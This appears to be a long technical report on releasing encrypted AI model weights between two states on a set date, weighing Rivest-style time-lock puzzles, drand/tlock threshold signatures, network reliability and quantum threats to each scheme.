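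Interest in faster squaring grew because blockchain developers wanted to use *verifiable delay functions*, which are slow sequential calculations, like Rivest's, whose answers other people can check quickly. The developers needed to know how much faster a cheat with special hardware could be, so in 2019 the VDF Alliance held a contest to speed up the squaring of 1,024-bit numbers on a rented FPGA. Supranational's *VDF FPGA Competition Round 1 Report* (2019) records that 18 teams signed up and five submitted designs, but only two teams' designs fully worked. The winner, Eric Pearson, cut the time per squaring from 50 to 28.6 nanoseconds, and later reached 25.2.

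The final round encouraged entirely different designs. The winning entry, whose designer wrote Jane Street's article, was slower, at 46 nanoseconds, but used less than half the area of the chip and about a quarter of the power. The designer estimated that a version filling the whole chip could solve LCS35 in a little over two months, about as long as Cryptophage took. Several skilled designers thus got results within about a factor of two of one another, which suggests that FPGAs could not get much faster without a new idea.

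A chip made only for squaring would be faster. *Time-lock encryption* mentions that such a chip might solve LCS35 in about six days, or 6.5 nanoseconds per squaring. This is a projection. The chip would cost far more to develop than an FPGA design, but that cost would not stop a state trying to obtain a frontier AI model.

### What B would have to do

The delay in a time-lock puzzle begins only when B starts computing the solution. Rivest and colleagues give the example of a ten-year puzzle that sits untouched for five years. The solver then still needs nearly ten more years, less any time saved by better technology. B must therefore start on the day it receives the puzzle, while A is still keeping its promise, and pay for years of computing that it hopes will be unnecessary. If a new government in B cancels the project to save money, the guarantee lapses without any action by A.

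The machine also has to keep running, but a pause only delays the result by the time the machine is off. Fabrot's computer stopped for holidays and power cuts, and he lost no more than that time. With a 2,048-bit n, the intermediate result is a single number that fits into 256 bytes, so B can save it every hour, keep copies in several countries and continue on a faster machine whenever one becomes available. If A bombs or seizes the computer, B loses at most an hour's work, as long as it has a copy and another machine.

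An undetected error would do more damage, since every later result would be wrong. For LCS35, Rivest described a check devised by Adi Shamir, a co-author of the 1996 paper. The solver picks a prime c of about 50 bits and works with remainders after dividing by c times n instead of n. Because c is prime, the solver knows φ(c) and can use the maker's shortcut to calculate the remainder that the running result should leave when divided by c. If the actual remainder differs, the solver returns to the last saved result that passed the check. Fabrot told the GMP mailing list that the library had done all 80 trillion squarings without a single failure.

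B's engineers can manage all this, but it is a long project for a single key. Rivest and colleagues thought their method needed so much computing that it might suit only simple puzzles that take less than a month to solve. Recent uses can be much shorter. *Time-Delayed Publicly Verifiable Quantum Computation for Classical Verifiers* (Mohammed, Abadi and Mahdi, 2026) uses a puzzle to hide the key for checking a quantum computer's answer until the computer has committed to that answer. In one of the paper's tests, the puzzle had to last at least 90 seconds. Misjudging the hardware by a factor of ten matters less at that scale because the user can choose a generous margin, whereas a tenfold margin on a five-year puzzle would make B wait 50 years.

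### How many squarings should A choose?

A has to choose t before it knows what machine will do the squaring. The table below applies the LCS35 results to two puzzles that A might set. It assumes that each machine runs continuously and that nobody replaces it with a faster one.

| Machine | Time for LCS35 | Puzzle set for 10 years on an FPGA | Puzzle set for 10 years on a custom chip |
|---|---|---|---|
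| Custom chip (projected) | 6 days | 11 months | 10 years |
| Cryptophage's FPGA | 2 months | 10 years | about 110 years |
| Fabrot's home computer | 3¼ to 3½ years | about 190 years | about 2,000 years |

If A assumes an FPGA and B secretly builds a custom chip, B has the weights in under a year. If A allows for a custom chip and B cannot get one, B will in practice never have them. Both failures come from misjudging B's hardware. A needs a limit on how early anyone can find the answer, and B needs assurance that an ordinary machine will find it within a certain time. Abadi, Ristea and Murdoch, in *Delegated Time-Lock Puzzle*, criticise existing puzzles for providing only the first.

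B also has a reason to hide how fast its hardware is, as Fabrot hid his whole project. During the negotiations, B would claim to have only ordinary computers so that A would set a smaller t. To learn how fast the best public hardware is, A could offer prizes for solving harmless puzzles and see when each prize is claimed, an approach that *Time-lock encryption* credits to Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum. The VDF Alliance ran a similar contest, whose second round offered $5,000 for every nanosecond that contestants saved. But a state that wanted A's weights would not reveal its best chip for prize money.

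A and B could agree on the machine in advance. A might supply B with a fast chip, or both might buy the same FPGA and set t to match its speed. This would keep B from being left with hardware that is too slow, as long as A has not tampered with the chip and B has spares. A would still have no protection if B built something faster. And if B planned to rent FPGAs from an American cloud company, the United States could cut off the squaring, as it cut off Fable 5.

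### Who opens the file first?

If anyone may use K, the party with the fastest hardware gets it first. That is unlikely to be B, which gave up its advanced AI programme and may have few good chip designers left. A rival of A's with a custom chip could have the model years before B does. If A designates B as the only recipient, an outsider who solves the puzzle early gains nothing without B's private key.

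The maker's shortcut creates another danger, because anyone who has p and q can open the puzzle at once, however large t is. Rivest and colleagues tell the maker to erase the two primes, but an engineer at A's laboratory could copy them first, and B would have good reason to pay for the copy. Stealing the model itself would mean smuggling out about two terabytes. Because A has given B the encrypted weights in advance, the engineer only needs to take two 1,024-bit primes, which fit into 256 bytes and could be written on a sheet of paper. Any leftover copy of K creates the same danger.

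Even a puzzle that takes exactly the intended time to solve is only a date trigger, so A loses control of the weights even if it keeps its promise. *Time-lock encryption* describes a scheme that avoids this problem for bitcoin. A company holds its customers' coins and gives them a puzzle containing the keys. Before anyone can solve it, the company moves the coins to new keys and issues a new puzzle, which makes the old one worthless. If the company disappears, the moves stop, and the customers recover their money by solving the latest puzzle. The scheme works as a dead-man switch that needs nobody to watch for the signal. A cannot do the same with weights, because an old set still works after A has issued a new one.

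A puzzle also leaves the release date uncertain by years. For precise timing, the 1996 paper itself recommends trusted agents who publish secrets on a schedule.

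## How do drand and tlock publish a decryption key on schedule?

An agent trusted to release a key on schedule might sell it early or refuse to release it. The drand network and tlock, an encryption tool that works with it, reduce both risks by dividing the agent's job among many organisations, none of which holds anything belonging to a particular user.

### From holding secrets to publishing them

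In *Timed-Release Crypto*, May (1994) reposted a proposal he had first sent to the Cypherpunks list in February 1993. The sender encrypts a message, lets copies circulate freely, and splits the key into pieces so that, for example, any five of eight can rebuild it. The sender then pays a different escrow agent to hold each piece until the agreed day and then publish it. May expected the agents to stay honest because they would not know what they were holding and rating services would test them with dummy deposits.

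B could not count on that ignorance, because A would know which agents had the pieces of its key and could persuade four of the eight to lose theirs. Those four would let down only one customer. In *Timed-release crypto and information economics*, May (1995) said he had meant the proposal to be more conceptual than practical.

In 1996, Rivest and colleagues designed agents that store nothing for their users. Each agent publishes a new secret of its own at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. To lock a piece of a key until a future hour, the user sends it to the agent, which encrypts it under that hour's secret and sends back the result. Anyone can calculate an earlier secret from a later one, but not the reverse. So if an agent skips an hour, anyone can calculate the missing secret once the agent publishes the next one.

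The user still has to contact the agent, which learns who is asking and for what date. Rivest and colleagues also described an offline version that uses pairs of keys. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt. The agent publishes a list of public keys for future dates and releases each private key when its date arrives. A list with one key for each day of the next fifty years would take up 3.6 megabytes. At drand's pace of one key every three seconds, the list would grow to about 105 gigabytes.

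*Time-Lapse Cryptography* (Rabin and Thorpe, 2006) specified a similar service run by a group. The group would publish a public key at one time and the private key at a fixed later time, and nobody would know the private key in between. The message would become readable "even if this revelation turns out to be undesirable to the sender". Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023) wrote in *tlock* that they knew of nobody who had put the service into operation.

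### Many servers, one signature

Drand, short for "distributed randomness", is open-source software that lets a group of servers produce random numbers together. The League of Entropy, a consortium that includes companies and universities, has run it as a free public service since 2019. In each round the servers jointly sign a message, and the signature supplies the random number.

The arithmetic uses points on an elliptic curve. Adding a point G to itself s times gives another point, written sG. A computer can find sG quickly even when s is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work back from sG to s. The servers first set up a shared secret:

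1. Each server picks a random number and gives every server, including itself, a different share of it.
2. Each server adds up the shares it has received. The total is its share of s, which is the sum of all the random numbers. No machine ever holds s itself.
3. The servers publish P = sG, the network's public key.

They then do the following in every round:

1. Each server converts the round number into a point on the curve, H(round).
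2. Each server multiplies that point by its own share of s and broadcasts the result, a partial signature.
3. Anyone who has enough partial signatures can combine them into the full signature, s·H(round).

To see how the last step works, suppose there are three servers, any two of which can sign, and s is 5. The shares lie on a straight line that starts at 5 and rises by 3 per server, so the servers hold 8, 11 and 14. Any two points fix a line, so any two servers could recover its starting value. Servers 1 and 2 would calculate 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, and servers 2 and 3 would calculate 3 × 11 − 2 × 14 = 5. The same arithmetic works on partial signatures, so neither server has to reveal its share. For servers 1 and 2, 2 × 8·H(round) − 11·H(round) = 5·H(round), which is the full signature.

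Quicknet, the League's newer network, works this way with much larger numbers. According to *`quicknet` is live on the League of Entropy mainnet* (Romailler, 2023), any 12 of its 22 servers could sign. Cloudflare, a founding member of the League, notes that a group smaller than the threshold can neither predict a signature nor influence it. Twelve servers that colluded could work out s, and with it every future signature. Eleven could block a round, since the other eleven would be one short of the threshold.

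The League can add or replace members without changing P. The servers "reshare" the secret, issuing new shares of the same s (drand, 2023). A key that A seals today may therefore depend on servers that did not exist when A and B signed their agreement.

### Why the rounds had to become independent

In the League's original network, the servers signed a combination of the round number and the previous round's signature. This linked the rounds in a chain, so nobody could know what the servers would sign more than one round ahead. A couldn't use this network to encrypt something to a round in 2030, because A would need to know now what the servers will sign in that round.

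In February 2022 the drand developers introduced an "unchained" mode, in which the servers sign only the round number. It reached the League's main network in March 2023. The first unchained network's signatures did not meet the technical standard, so quicknet followed on 23 August 2023.

Romailler argues that chaining the signatures would hardly delay an attacker who wanted a distant one. The attacker would have to calculate every signature before it, but anyone with enough shares to work out s could do that on their own computer, much faster than the network does.

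### How tlock seals a key to a round

In 2001 Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin published a practical form of *identity-based encryption*, in which any text, such as an email address, can serve as a public key. An authority with a master secret calculates the matching private key and gives it to the right person. Boneh and Franklin suggested timed release as one application, with a date included in the text.

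HP built such a service in 2002. Chan and Blake, in *Scalable, Server-Passive, User-Anonymous Timed Release Cryptography*, object that its server had to send each recipient a separate private key. In their own design, the server publishes the same signed statement of the time for everyone. They compare it to GPS, whose operators broadcast the time without needing to know who is listening.

The League was already publishing drand signatures for another purpose, and each signature has the same mathematical form as a private key in Boneh and Franklin's system. In tlock, the round number serves as the public key and the round's signature as the private key. The League's servers do no extra work, and their operators need not know that anyone is using the signatures this way. A network could sign a description of a condition instead of a round number, but it would then have to check whether the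 condition had been met.

The method depends on a *pairing*, a function e that takes two points and gives a value in which their multipliers become exponents:

e(aX, bY) = e(X, Y)^(ab)

To seal K to a round, A does the following:

1. A picks a secret number r and calculates U = rG.
2. A calculates e(P, H(round))^r and turns the result into a mask, a string of random-looking bits.
3. A hides K under the mask, publishes U and the masked K, and erases r.

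When the round arrives, B takes the signature s·H(round) and calculates e(U, s·H(round)). This is the same value that A used, so it gives B the same mask:

e(P, H(round))^r = e(sG, H(round))^r = e(G, H(round))^(rs)

e(U, s·H(round)) = e(rG, s·H(round)) = e(G, H(round))^(rs)

Both calculations produce e(G, H(round)) raised to the power r times s. A knows r and gets the effect of s from the network's public key, P, without knowing s. B knows neither secret, but gets the effect of r from U and the effect of s from the signature. If r is 4 and s is 5, both get the twentieth power of e(G, H(round)). Before the signature appears, B has rG and sG but no known way to combine r and s in the exponent.

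The real scheme adds a check that fails if someone has altered the package. The mask hides a random number, which in turn hides K, and A derives r from the random number and K together. After opening the package, B can recalculate r and confirm that rG equals U.

Gailly and colleagues analyse an attacker who can obtain the signature for any round except the one needed for decryption, in any order. They argue that such an attacker learns nothing about K, so B gains no advantage by collecting years of earlier signatures. They rely on existing results for Boneh and Franklin's system and leave the full proof to a later version of the paper.

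The analysis does not account for real time. Anyone who knows the signing key s can calculate the signature for a 2030 round today. The delay lasts only while the number of operators willing to sign early is below the threshold needed to produce a signature.

### Which round is midnight on 1 January 2030?

Quicknet started at Unix time 1692803367, which counts the seconds since the beginning of 1970 in UTC. Its servers produce a round every three seconds. Midnight UTC on 1 January 2030 will be Unix time 1893456000, so A calculates:

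1893456000 − 1692803367 = 200,652,633 seconds

200,652,633 ÷ 3 = 66,884,211 intervals

66,884,211 + 1 = round 66,884,212

The formula adds 1 because the first round takes place at the start time itself, according to the documentation of Filecoin, a blockchain project that uses drand. drand's *Verifying the `quicknet` beacons on Ethereum* (2025) describes a test that used round 20,986,100. The formula dates that round to 21 August 2025, which fits the article's publication five days later.

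The sealed key is tied to the round number, so it can be decrypted on the right date only if the network keeps to its schedule. After an interruption, Quicknet's catch-up setting has the servers work through missed rounds at two-second intervals until they are back on time, according to drand.

Unlike with a puzzle, B has nothing to compute between the sealing and the release.

### Why the size of the file hardly matters

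Gailly and colleagues tested tlock on a desktop computer with a 12-core AMD processor. Their version in the programming language Go sealed 539 keys a second and opened 1,014. A version for web browsers was slower. It sealed 26 keys a second, or one every 38 milliseconds, and opened 56.

These times do not depend on the size of the file, because tlock seals only a short key, while an ordinary encryption program called age encrypts the data. Docs.rs' *tlock*, the documentation for a version written in Rust, gives the sealed key's length as 16 bytes. A's 32-byte K would therefore go into a small age file, and tlock would seal that file's 16-byte key. Decrypting two terabytes of weights at one gigabyte a second would take about half an hour, but tlock's part would take about a millisecond.

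The test predates quicknet, which has a longer public key and 48-byte signatures instead of 96-byte ones. The switch made sealing somewhat slower, but even a tenfold slowdown would make no practical difference for a single key.

### Adding a lock for B

A encrypts K with B's public key before sealing it with tlock, so that only B can read it. The instructions in drand's *tlock* show the same arrangement with a password for the inner layer of encryption, and list PGP, a widely used encryption program, as an alternative. Chan and Blake combined both layers in a single scheme, which they say can halve the overhead, though the saving hardly matters for a 32-byte key.

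The inner lock protects A from an outsider who gets a leaked signature from the operators, but not from B, which has the private key and a strong incentive to bribe the operators of twelve servers.

### Can the operators refuse to open B's file?

On the release date, operators controlling at least twelve servers must sign the round. A, or a government with power over the operators, can pressure them not to. But they cannot refuse B alone, because the signature for round 66,884,212 opens every file that anyone has sealed to that round. If the operators give the signature to a company waiting to open auction bids, the company can pass it on to B. By contrast, May's agents could lose one customer's piece, and HP's server could withhold one customer's private key.

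A would also struggle to keep a published signature from reaching B. The signature is only 48 bytes long, so a diplomat could read it out over the telephone as 96 letters and digits. B would not have to trust whoever passed it on, because B can check that e(G, s·H(round)) equals e(P, H(round)).

The strength of this protection depends on how many other people need the same round. Quicknet has 28,800 rounds a day, and none depends on the one before, so operators willing to change their software could skip round 66,884,212 and continue three seconds later. On the older chained network, skipping a round would have stopped all later ones. With the secrets that Rivest and colleagues proposed, the next publication would have revealed the missing one. Other users might well choose midnight on New Year's Day, but skipping a round at an odd moment in the night could affect only B's file.

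A can make a refusal much harder by sealing K to many rounds. The tlock program accepts several round numbers for the same file, as Gailly and colleagues show in a presentation of the scheme, and the signature for any one of them can open it. On quicknet, each extra copy of the sealed 16-byte key adds 128 bytes, so A could cover all 10.5 million rounds in 2030 with about 1.3 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the weights. One desktop computer would need about five and a half hours to do this at the speed measured in the 2023 test. The League could then keep K from B throughout 2030 only by stopping the whole network for the year.

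B would have to ask for these extra copies before signing the agreement. It cannot make them itself, because it does not know K.

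## Can a key-publishing network be relied on for years?

B's file could stay locked even if A never interfered with the League of Entropy. The League's members are volunteers who can leave, and the developers who maintain its software can run out of money. The League can also close a network, as it did in 2023 with its first one for timed encryption.

### Six years of service

Cloudflare, Kudelski Security, the software company Protocol Labs, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile founded the League of Entropy in 2019. The League launched its production network on 10 August 2020, with Filecoin as the first user (League of Entropy, 2020). In October 2023, drand wrote that the servers had published a signature every 30 seconds for three years "without missing a single beat". At the end of February 2026, drand's status page showed 100 per cent uptime for the previous 90 days.

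These figures come from the people who run the service, but anyone can collect the signatures and check whether any are missing, which is what matters most to B. A late signature looks the same as one published on time, but B could tolerate a few hours' delay.

A user can also have trouble while the network is running. IsDown's *Outage in filecoin* (2024) reports that many Filecoin computers fell out of sync for about two hours in September 2024 because they could not verify drand's output. The cause of the verification failure is unclear, though Filecoin's developers responded by patching their own software. B would likewise need to keep a working copy of the program that opens its file.

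Six years of operation is a short record on which to base a ten-year guarantee. A network with a 10 per cent chance of closing each year would have a 53 per cent chance of lasting six years and a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten.

The League has grown slowly. In March 2023, drand counted 18 organisations running at least 21 servers. By October, quicknet had 22 servers and needed signatures from 12 of them. Randamu (2025), the company that maintains the drand software, announced in July 2025 that Chengdu University of Information Technology had joined. The League's website now lists more than twenty organisations, while an undated drand page gives the number as 15. A and B would need a more reliable list before depending on these operators.

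### The closure of fastnet

The League launched fastnet, its first production network that tlock could use, on 1 March 2023. Romailler's *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* explains that the drand code did not follow a draft technical standard. The servers' elliptic curve has two groups of points, and the standard called for a different label when turning data into points of each, but the code used the same label for both. This did not make the signatures insecure, but most other programs could not verify them.

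The developers had opened a test version in February, and several programs had verified its signatures. No one noticed the flaw until a user tried a program written in C++. A second team found it independently within weeks.

The League considered leaving fastnet as it was, closing it at once, or running it alongside a corrected network, which would have increased the load on the servers by 90 per cent. Its members voted to launch the corrected network, quicknet, and close fastnet over several months. Anyone can copy and pass on fastnet's signatures, so the League does not know who relies on them and could not warn those users directly.

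Lotteries and other users of random numbers could switch to quicknet. But a file sealed to a fastnet round due after the closure would never open, and Romailler advised people to re-issue such files on the new network. B could not re-issue K, because only someone who knows K can seal it again. A might still know K, but if it had turned against B, it could choose not to reseal it. A closure therefore gives A back the choice that the sealing was meant to remove. Sealing K to every round in 2030 would not help, since all those rounds depend on the same network secret, s.

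The closing date for fastnet kept changing. Romailler's notice of July 2023 gave December 2023. In October, drand expected to close the network in the first quarter of 2024, and it later told the remaining users to move by 31 October 2024. A revised version of the first notice, *fastnet to be sunset, long live quicknet*, says only "as soon as possible". On a newer drand website, *fastnet sunsetting dates are set* (2025) has unrelated filler text where the dates should be. A file sealed until the summer of 2024, which the first notice treated as lost, may therefore have opened.

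During the closure, the League planned to cut fastnet from 21 servers to 14, and the number needed to sign from 11 to 8. Fewer operators would then have needed to collude to open files early.

Romailler wrote that the members would delete their shares of fastnet's secret. There is no confirmation in the later notices that they did, and outsiders could not verify a deletion. Someone who sealed a file to a fastnet round due in 2030 therefore cannot tell whether the file is lost for good or a few former operators can still read it.

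### What would happen if the whole League closed?

The quicknet documentation, drand's *Timelock Encryption*, gives a similar warning: "If the League of Entropy shuts down, members would delete their keys." Files sealed to later rounds would then stay closed unless quantum computers one day broke the encryption.

Deleting the keys protects people who wanted their files to stay shut until the agreed date. If the members published s instead, every sealed file would open at once, including those meant for 2040. Publishing s would be an early opening for A, while deleting it would be a failure to open for B.

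A handover would avoid both. drand's *Security Model* says that a resharing can move the secret to an entirely different group of servers if enough of the old servers to sign, and enough of the new ones, take part. The League could therefore pass quicknet to a successor, and B's file would still open on time. But the League has not promised a handover, and its stated plan is deletion.

### A test network loses its servers

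The League tries out new software on a separate test network. In February 2024, three of the four sets of rounds it was running there stopped for about 45 minutes. *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* (McClurg, 2024) traces the decline of the main set over the previous nine months.

The network had started with 12 servers, of which 7 had to sign. Two failed to complete a resharing in May 2023. A third dropped out because its operator had not upgraded and had stopped responding properly. The network lost a fourth after a new employee accidentally overwrote its key. That left eight, one more than the minimum needed to sign.

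The developers then released an update in which some servers fell back to unencrypted connections while others still expected encrypted ones, so too few servers could reach one another to produce signatures on time. A patch fixed this, but the resharing planned for that day ran into more bugs and became the second attempt in a row to fail. The developers gave up after some members in Asia had worked past midnight.

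Nobody lost a file, and finding such faults is the purpose of a test network. The gradual loss of servers is more worrying for B than the 45-minute interruption. Service resumes once someone repairs failed connections, but if 11 of quicknet's 22 servers lost their shares between two resharings, the other 11 could neither sign nor create new shares, and s would be lost.

### A flaw that exposed the whole secret

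McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, describes a more serious problem. Each drand server accepts commands from its own operator and messages from the other servers. Version 2.0, released in June 2024, mistakenly accepted both through the connection that the other servers used. A dishonest member could therefore have sent commands in other operators' names:

1. The member proposes a resharing that leaves out some of the servers.
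2. It accepts the proposal on behalf of the others.
3. It repeats this, lowering the number of servers needed to sign each time, until only its own servers remain.
4. It works out s from their shares.

One operator could therefore have done what normally takes twelve servers. StorSwift, a member of the League, reported the flaw on 18 February 2025, after one of its programmers studied the code to write another version. The developers released a fix the next day.

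The flaw had existed for about eight months. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited it on a major network, because honest operators would have noticed at once that someone was removing their servers. That is good evidence that no such attack happened, but noticing one would not have helped A much, because by then the attacker would have had s, and B would already have had the encrypted weights and the wrapped key. A lottery can switch to a new network after an attack, but A has no way to take back the files B already holds.

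The faulty code had passed review. The developers had changed so much at once that reviewers had to read 70,000 lines, and an outside audit had covered only the cryptographic changes. McClurg added that the team hoped to raise money for more audits and had not been able to fund rewards for people who report flaws.

### Who maintains drand, and who pays?

Protocol Labs looked after drand for its first four years as a production service, then turned the team into a separate company, Randamu. In *Announcing Randamu!*, Romailler, McClurg and colleagues promised to keep maintaining the software and coordinating the League while developing commercial products.

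Randamu raised $3.3 million from early investors, according to its co-founder and chief executive, Erick Watson. In May 2025, it set up a Swiss non-profit, the Threshold Association, to oversee such networks and reward their operators with a planned cryptocurrency. This could have given the operators a steady income. However, Watson (2026) refers to "Randamu's 2023-2025 chapter" as past. He now advises start-ups at Protocol Labs and elsewhere, but still lists stewardship of the League and drand among his activities.

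In March 2026, Rekhan and Daniels (2026) announced $120,000 for drand's operation and maintenance in *Filecoin ProPGF Batch 2 (General Track)*. In August, Filecoin (2026) committed another $31,000 until the end of the year to the project, which is still listed as "Drand by Randamu". The money pays for high-reliability relays, which pass the signatures on to users, and for a resharing every quarter. Karma, a website that tracks the grants, also lists on-call staff. The members run their servers for free.

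Filecoin has a strong reason to keep paying for drand, because it needs drand's random numbers to produce new blocks and classes them as essential. But any sound source of random numbers would do, so Filecoin could move to a new network next year and lose nothing. B, however, needs signatures made with the same s for as long as its file is sealed. If the League again decided to replace an old network, Filecoin, its main funder, might have no reason to object.

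### Collusion without a trace

If the operators of any twelve quicknet servers secretly pooled their shares to work out s, they could calculate future signatures early. The network would go on publishing as usual, and the early signatures would be identical to the ones published later. If the operators sold B the signature for 1 January 2030 in 2027, this would harm A, but A would find out only if someone talked or B used the model carelessly. B could detect the failure it fears, a refusal to sign, because everyone can see the gap this leaves in the published signatures.

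Regular resharing makes it harder for a thief to gather enough shares over time. In the earlier example with three servers, the secret was 5 and the shares were 8, 11 and 14. A resharing might replace them with 4, 3 and 2, which lie on a different line that also starts at 5. A thief with server 1's old share and server 2's new one would calculate 2 × 8 − 3 = 13 instead of 5. But servers 1 and 2 could still recover the 5 from their old shares. If enough operators keep their shares from the same period, they can recover s even years after leaving the League. A has to trust past and future operators as well as the present ones.

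When quicknet started, 18 organisations ran its 22 servers. The eight organisations with the most servers controlled twelve between them, enough to produce a round. The top seven controlled eleven and could have blocked a round, because only eleven other servers would have remained.

Governments can pressure organisations within their reach. The League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* lists 24 partners by country. Eight have a location in the United States, six are in Switzerland and three are in China. Some may run only relays or test servers, so the list does not show how many shares each partner holds. Still, if A is the United States, its courts may reach enough operators, or nearly enough, to block a round, while China would need much more help from abroad to do so.

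A would use such powers to order operators within its reach not to sign, and everyone would notice. B would use them to demand operators' shares, and it could order the operators to keep quiet about it. Operators anywhere might give in. Anthropic obeyed the US government within hours although it disagreed and had customers to lose, and a university that runs a server as a public service has less reason to fight. If a government told operators that the next round would release a frontier AI model, some might switch off their servers without being ordered to.

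A could also attack the servers over the internet. According to drand's *Security Model*, the attacker would have to block almost all of the servers' messages, because even one working server could collect and combine any partial signatures that got through. Signing would resume when the attack ended or the operators moved their servers to new addresses. Such an attack could delay B's key, but A would have to keep it up for years to withhold the key for good.

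### Is there another service?

Few alternatives have gone beyond a design or a trial. The most relevant is timelock.zone, described in *TLCS protocols for time-locked encryption* (2023) by researchers connected with Aragon, a project that builds voting tools for online groups. Users would choose a day up to ten years ahead and receive an ordinary public key. The service would publish the matching private key on that day.

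Several participants would create each key together. Each would make a private number, seal it to the chosen drand round and erase the original. When the round arrived, anyone could open all the numbers and add them up to get the private key. As long as at least one participant had really erased its number, the others could not calculate the key early without help from drand's operators.

Aragon ZK Research's *TimeLock Cryptographic Service* offers only an early trial version and warns that its keys are "for testing purposes only". The association behind Aragon has since dissolved, and the research team, now called AZKR Research, says it is building a different network for identity checks. I found no mention of a full launch of timelock.zone on the team's pages. The service would not have been an independent backup to drand, because it needs drand's signatures and would fail if drand closed.

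### A network run by the treaty's parties

Because drand's software is open source, A and B could set up their own network with neutral states. Money should not be an obstacle. Filecoin's two grants for drand in 2026 total $151,000, although volunteers provide the servers. The agreement could require operators to stay for the full term, attend resharings and hand over their shares if they leave. B could not enforce such terms against the League because it has no contract with it.

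The parties would have to decide how many servers must sign. Suppose there are 15, with A running four, B four and neutral states seven. The table shows how many neutral servers each party would need in addition to its own.

| Servers needed to sign | Neutral servers A needs to block release | Neutral servers B needs to open early |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 0 | 8 (only 7 exist) |

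If eight servers must sign, B needs four neutral servers to open the file early, and A needs four to block the release. If twelve must sign, B cannot open the file early without one of A's servers, but A can block the release alone. B should therefore insist on a threshold close to half of the servers. Even then, if A withdrew its four servers in a dispute, the network could lose only three more and keep running.

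A treaty network would also lack the League's many unrelated users. If it existed only to release A's weights, blocking a round would hurt only B. Its operators would know what they were guarding, and both sides would know whom to bribe or threaten. The parties could open the network to the public, so that a missing round would also disrupt auctions and blockchains. But it would take years to attract users who depended on it that heavily, and A would have to agree to admit them. Alternatively, A could seal copies of K to both networks, so that B could still open the file if one closed, but the operators of either could then collude to open it early.

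## Will an encrypted weight file stay sealed against quantum computers and new attacks?

Even if no operator colludes and no server fails, someone with a large enough quantum computer could open B's file early by calculating the secret from numbers the network has already published. Ordinary computers cannot do this in any reasonable time.

It would threaten some of the file's locks much more than others:

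- **The cipher on the weights.** A encrypts the weights with the 256-bit key K. This is symmetric encryption, in which the same key locks and unlocks the file.
- **The wrapped key.** A hides K behind a time-lock puzzle, which is only as strong as its modulus n, or behind tlock, which depends on drand's elliptic curve.
- **B's own lock.** A may first encrypt K with B's public key, so that nobody else can use it.
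- **The signatures.** Anyone who can forge drand's signature for a 2042 round can open every file that tlock has sealed to it.

### How Shor's algorithm finds the secret

The mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm in 1994 that breaks both the puzzle and tlock. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, and a group of qubits can hold a combination of many numbers at once. Measuring the qubits yields only one number, so the algorithm must make that number reveal a pattern across all the numbers in the combination.

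For a puzzle, the pattern is how often the powers of a number repeat. In the earlier example with n = 77, the powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, returning to 1 at 2^30. Halfway through this cycle, 2^15 leaves 43. Since 43² leaves 1, 77 must divide 43² − 1, which is 42 × 44. But 77 divides neither 42 nor 44, so it must share one prime factor with each, 7 with 42 and 11 with 44. With these primes, the attacker can take A's shortcut. For a real n, the cycle is far too long to find by listing powers. A quantum computer calculates the powers for a vast combination of exponents together, then applies the quantum Fourier transform, which turns the spacing of the repeats into something it can measure.

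For drand, the attacker wants to find s in P = sG. The quantum computer calculates xG − yP for many pairs of x and y. This equals (x − ys)G, so if s is 5, raising y by 1 and x by 5 leaves the result unchanged. The same transform reveals that spacing, which gives the attacker s. The attacker could also start from any published signature, because each one is s times a known point.

One such calculation would open every file sealed to the network, for every future round. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes similar attacks on blockchain protocols, where one quantum computation on a fixed public number yields a secret that ordinary computers can use from then on. The attacker could sell that secret. Resharing would not help, because s stays the same. Gailly and colleagues acknowledge that a quantum computer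 would "completely compromise all encrypted data" in tlock.

### Why the cipher on the weights survives

Shor's algorithm needs a repeating pattern, and a good symmetric cipher has none that anyone knows how to exploit. That leaves the attacker with Grover's algorithm, a general quantum search method that finds one key among N in about √N steps. A 256-bit key therefore takes about 2^128 steps, or roughly 10^25 years at a million steps a second.

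Babbush and colleagues explain why Grover's algorithm does not threaten Bitcoin mining, which is also a brute-force search. Correcting the quantum computer's errors uses up nearly all the speedup, and the search is hard to share among machines, so a hundred quantum computers would finish only ten times sooner than one. Even if a quantum computer could test a guess every microsecond, which Babbush and colleagues call a "fantastical assumption", it would be over 400 times slower than one popular mining machine. A search for K would face the same obstacles.

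The 16-byte key that tlock seals is a much easier target than K. A search for its 128 bits would take about 2^64 steps, or nearly 600,000 years on the same imaginary machine, which is still ample for a seal of fifteen years.

### How large a quantum computer would it take?

Physical qubits are error-prone, so designers combine many of them into a single, more reliable *logical qubit*. Most of the running time is spent on *Toffoli gates*, basic operations that take a lot of resources to perform reliably.

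RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the same kind of modulus as Rivest's puzzle. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit modulus in eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits, but with a longer running time of less than a week. His design uses about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, over about nine runs of twelve hours each. He assumes qubits on a flat grid, each connected only to its neighbours, with one error per thousand operations and a round of error correction every microsecond. Under these assumptions, he saw no way to cut the number of qubits another tenfold.

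Later designs use fewer qubits by assuming different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) packs logical qubits more densely, but Babbush and colleagues object that each physical qubit would need ten connections and that nobody has simulated its error-correcting codes extensively. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using single atoms that lasers hold and move. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using superconducting circuits that rarely suffer bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error.

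| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney | 2,048-bit modulus | under 1 million | under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | 2,048-bit modulus | under 100,000 | nearly a month |
| Cain and colleagues | 2,048-bit modulus | about 102,000 | 97 days |
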